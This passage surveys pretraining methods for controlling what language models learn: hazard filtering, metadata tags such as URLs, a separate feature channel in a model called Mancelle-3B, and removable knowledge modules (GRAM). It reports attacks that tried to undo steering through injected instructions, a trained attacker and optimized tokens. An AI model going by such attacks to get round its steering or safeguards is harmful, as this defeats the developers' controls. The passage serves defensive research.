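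But that result is weak evidence against a narrow hazard filter. A grade of 0 excludes text with mild profanity or a casual mention of alcohol, so this filter covered much more than dangerous instructions. The test also measured whether a model's answers looked harmful, without checking whether they were correct. A model that knew nothing about explosives could agree to help and then give useless instructions.

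A very capable model might be able to work out knowledge that a filter removed. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even then, because the model would have to reason at length about the subject. If it reasoned in writing, a classifier monitoring it would have much more text from which to detect a dangerous request. They still recommend using other safeguards.

The case for tagging is much stronger for toxicity than for weapons. A model trained on insults does little harm if it doesn't produce them, and it has to recognize insults to help moderate a forum. With a protocol for making a virus more dangerous, the problem is that the model contains the information at all. A developer can remove hazardous biology and tag toxic language in the same corpus.

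Rewriting harmful text can also give a model some exposure to a subject without the original wording. In *Safety Pretraining*, adding rewritten text brought the attack success rate below the rate for unfiltered text. The rewrites were meant to keep as much factual content as possible, which works for a history of racist violence, where the facts are worth learning. But a rewritten weapons protocol that kept its facts would be as dangerous as the original.

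## Tagging text with metadata or many features

Tagging text as good or bad requires a classifier to score nearly every sentence. But many documents already come with labels, such as the web address in a FineWeb record, that a developer can use as tags without running any model. Alternatively, a developer can run a large model over the corpus to tag each passage with dozens of features.

### Labels that come with the document

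In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (2019) used existing labels to train a 1.63-billion-parameter model. They collected 140 gigabytes of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums, and started each training sequence with a control code, an early kind of control token, that identified its source.

A user could then choose the kind of text by choosing the code. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene with the horror code and a customer's opinion of a kitchen tool with the reviews code. For one collection of web pages, Keskar and colleagues put each page's URL at the start, and users could make up new URLs to request a subject or a date.

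CTRL always expects a code, which is inconvenient in a general-purpose model. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, avoid this by ending training without tags. Their method, MeCo, has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with the address of its website, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss is masked on the address.
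2. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the documents have no addresses. The learning rate continues on the same schedule.

The main MeCo model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM. It averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for standard training. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data. At other model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, the gain was 0.2 to 0.6 points.

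Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate random variation, they repeated the last 10% of the standard run with three different sets of data and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Repeating whole runs would probably show more variation.

Without the cooldown, a model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3 when tested without them. Leaving 10% of documents untagged at random throughout training gave an average of 56.4, slightly worse than using the cooldown.

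The addresses improve the benchmark scores even when they are meaningless. Replacing each one with a random string also gave 56.7, while keeping only the ending, such as "org", gave 56.2. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tags help mainly by marking which documents belong together.

Real addresses can also steer the model even after the cooldown. Prompting it with "en.wikipedia.org" made its output several times less toxic than the standard model's, as measured by Detoxify. On a common-sense test without worked examples, it scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

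Tagging documents with their web addresses takes little compute and can influence a model's style, but an address is a poor substitute for a hazard label. A journal's website may contain both a dangerous virology protocol and thousands of harmless papers, and all of them would get the same tag. Harm tags would also make it risky to end training with a cooldown on untagged text, because the model would finish on harmful text that isn't marked as harmful. A developer who wants both harm tags and a cooldown could leave flagged documents out of the cooldown.

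### Which metadata help, and where to put them

Later experiments had more mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They compared tagging documents with full URLs, quality grades, and topic and format labels, leaving a random 10% of documents untagged.

Only the addresses sped up training. The model trained with addresses matched the standard model's final benchmark average after 60 billion tokens, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. With the examples, it finished at 47.8 and the standard model at 46.7. Without them, it finished at 46.9 and the standard model at 46.7.

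Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo itself and found no improvement over standard training. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may explain this. A developer should therefore test MeCo on a small model before counting on it to save a third of the data.

Topic and format labels didn't speed up training, but they were useful for steering. The software can also strengthen a tag's effect by comparing the model's predictions with and without it:

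adjusted score = score without tag + γ × (score with tag − score without tag)

Each score is the model's raw output for a possible next token. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary effect of the tag, and Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. The method requires two predictions per token, which roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text.

In a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that labels placed before the document helped only if they were detailed. They also tried training the model to predict labels placed after the document. The table shows average benchmark scores with five worked examples. Standard training scored 46.7.

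| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality grade, rounded to a whole number | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1 | not reported |

The rounded grade probably did little because FineWeb-Edu had already removed everything below grade 3, leaving only three possible values. The gain from the more detailed score is another reason to store raw scores.

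These gains are small, and some of them may not come from the information in the labels. Adding five blank tokens, which contained no label but which the model could learn to use, gave 0.4 points. A model trained with both the address and the detailed quality score learned faster at first but finished about level with one trained without metadata.

The tag's position also affects how a developer can use it later. A developer can use a tag placed before the text to steer what the model generates. Placing the tag after the text trains the model to classify that text, which is closer to how SafeBeam uses the harm tag.

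### Hundreds of features in a separate channel

All of these tags share the model's input with ordinary text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, consider this a weakness, because whoever writes the text can then influence how the model behaves. They illustrate this with a corpus drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the source, an untagged model effectively calculates:

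P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, f) × P(f | text)

A few sentences that sound like Reddit raise the second factor for Reddit, and the model continues in that style. If the developer supplies f directly, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text.

Castillo and colleagues didn't want to choose a few properties in advance, so they took a broad set of tags from a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. They prepared the data in four steps:

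1. They cut documents into segments of 128 tokens and swapped the continuations at 15% of the boundaries. This made earlier text a poorer guide to what came next, so that the model would rely more on the tags.
2. They ran each segment separately through Google's Gemma 3 4B as far as layer 22. The autoencoder turned the activity there into 65,536 features, and they kept each feature's highest value in the segment.
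3. They kept 16,261 features that were neither too rare nor too common and that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged to be clear and consistent. They then grouped similar features and selected 844 groups, called conditioning units, which cover 7,208 features.
4. For each segment, they gave the model between 1 and 48 units that were active and up to 48 that were not.

The resulting model, Mancelle-3B, has an encoder that reads the units and a decoder that reads and writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every layer, but it sends nothing back to the encoder, so the text can't overwrite the units. The decoder also learns to predict the units for the next segment, so the model can write without anyone choosing them. To steer the model, a user supplies a target set of units derived from examples or a one-sentence description.

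#### Steering and robustness

Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-3B on 54 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, repeated to reach about 500 billion, and then fine-tuned it on conversations. They asked it to answer ordinary questions while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as rental services or electrical circuits. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency.

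They then tried to remove the concept with three attacks. In the first, a language model proposed up to eight instructions to add to the question. In the second, they trained an attacker model to write such instructions. In the third, they added four artificial tokens and optimized their vectors directly, using the model's weights.

| Model and steering method | Concept score | Fluency | Score kept, proposed instructions | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Score kept, artificial tokens |
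|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow steering prompts | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on lists of units | 1.13 | 1.06 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
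| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

The two Pythia models are the most informative comparison because they learned from the same steered conversations as Mancelle-3B, but only after pretraining and through the prompt. The version with steering prompts scored higher than Mancelle-3B before any attack and after the first one (1.41 compared with 1.23). The artificial tokens reduced its score to 0.56, while Mancelle-3B still scored 1.06. Training on steered conversations therefore accounts for much of the ability to steer, and the separate channel seems to matter most against stronger attacks.

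Castillo and colleagues tested the design more directly in a smaller experiment, comparing a 412-million-parameter version with an ordinary model of about the same size trained on the same data. After the attacks, the version with the separate channel had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, and the ordinary model scored no more than 0.83 with any steering method.

#### Limits

Mancelle-3B scored 0.317 on a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning and coding, slightly below Pythia's 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the training data almost ten times. But the smaller version scored 0.154, compared with 0.221 for the ordinary model trained on the same data, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The design itself may reduce general ability, at least in small models.

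They also warn that an attacker might write text that changes the units the model predicts for itself, though they expect this to require access to the weights. The experiments probably reveal little about this risk, because at the steering strength used in the attacks, the chosen units fully replaced the model's own predictions for the answer. The attacker therefore had few ways to influence the units.

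The channel gives much less protection against someone who can alter the model's internal calculations. When the artificial tokens could also write directly into 14 of the decoder's layers, the model kept only 28% of its concept score. As with control tokens, anyone running the model themselves could also choose different units. Because the concepts were mostly harmless subjects, the results don't show how well the units would suppress toxic language or dangerous instructions.

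### What the features cost

Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers. If the parameters are spread evenly across them, running 22 layers uses about 2.6 billion parameters, so labeling takes about 2 × 2.6 billion, or 5.2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. Training a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 3 billion, or 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. On these figures, labeling takes 29% as much compute as training when the model trains on each token once.

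For Mancelle-3B, the true share is higher because many of its parameters add little compute per token. About a quarter are in lookup tables, and the encoder processes only around two dozen units per segment. The published dimensions imply that roughly 1.2 billion parameters process each text token, which would put labeling at 72% of training compute. Castillo and colleagues estimate about 50% for a corpus used once, which is between the earlier figure and this one. Their own labels took only 5% to 10% because they reused the same text many times.

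The next table compares three kinds of tag for a 7-billion-parameter model that processes each token once. The GPU-hours assume 40% utilization, as in the earlier estimates.

| Tag | FLOP per token | Share of training compute | H100-hours for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web address | none | 0% | none |
| Score from a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder | 8 × 10⁸ | 1.9% | 8,400 |
| Features from 22 layers of a 4-billion-parameter model | 5.2 × 10⁹ | 12% | 55,000 |

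At $3.39 per GPU-hour, the features would cost about $186,000, compared with $29,000 for the encoder's scores. But for a model with 400 billion active parameters, the features would add only about 0.2% to training compute. They are therefore hardest to justify for small models, the only ones anyone has tested them on so far.

Adding a web address to each document lengthens the text slightly. If the address and its label take 10 tokens and the average document has 1,000, the model processes 1% more tokens.

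Storage may be a bigger obstacle than compute. The compressed dataset for Mancelle-3B takes up 2.7 terabytes. At the same rate, 15 trillion tokens would need about 750 terabytes, more than ten times as much as the plain text.

If the only aim is faster training, generating labels with a language model can use more compute than it saves. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a short topic for each document, which worked almost as well as using web addresses but took about 1,500 GPU-hours. Training the 1.6-billion-parameter model with MeCo took 1,536 GPU-hours, while the standard model that matched it took 2,304. Writing the topics therefore took about twice as many GPU-hours as they could have saved.

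### A few tags or many

A single good-or-bad tag fixes the target before training, and changing it requires new labels and probably a new training run. The best reason to use as many as 844 units is that a developer can often describe a new target by combining units the model has already learned.

But a broad set of tags can still miss the rare subjects that a hazard filter is meant to find. Castillo and colleagues dropped any feature active in fewer than 0.001% of segments, then chose the groups that best covered the corpus. Both steps favor common subjects. If only a few thousand segments describe how to make a virus more transmissible, the resulting set may have no tag for that subject.

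Checking the labels is also harder than with a single classifier. Measuring precision with 400 labeled segments per unit would take about 338,000 labels for the 844 units, compared with 400 for one hazard classifier. When Castillo and colleagues reviewed 150 features by hand, they agreed with about 80% of GPT-5.6 Luna's judgments.

Tagging text with many features, like using Essential AI's broad labels, is most useful when the targets may change. This is particularly true for tone, style and subject matter, where mistakes do less harm. A developer could also use a dedicated hazard classifier, but should test the combination first, because Fan and colleagues found that adding a second label could cancel the benefit of the first.

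### Training removable modules from document labels

Document labels can also determine which part of a model learns from each text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge.

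The model trains as usual on ordinary text. On a document labeled as virology, it still uses its general knowledge to make predictions, but training updates only the virology module. The developer can later delete that module to remove the knowledge, or keep it in a version for approved scientists. With four modules, one training run produces 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

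The researchers tested GRAM on a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed its knowledge about as well as filtering the data would have, without reducing general performance. That knowledge was also about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as after filtering, whereas the effects of an unlearning method were easy to reverse. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

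Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete real tasks. Like filtering, GRAM has difficulty with dangerous knowledge that is closely tied to general knowledge.

GRAM requires more detailed labels than filtering does, because the scorer must assign documents to specific categories. A developer also needs a rule for documents that fit two categories, such as a paper on software for designing viruses. Recall matters as much as it does for filtering. If the scorer misses a virology paper, the general part of the model learns from it, and deleting the module won't reliably remove that knowledge.

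False positives do less harm than they do with filtering, but only for some users. If the scorer labels a harmless vaccine paper as virology, what the model learns from it goes into the virology module. Scientists with access to that module still benefit from the paper, while everyone else gets a model that has learned little or nothing from it.
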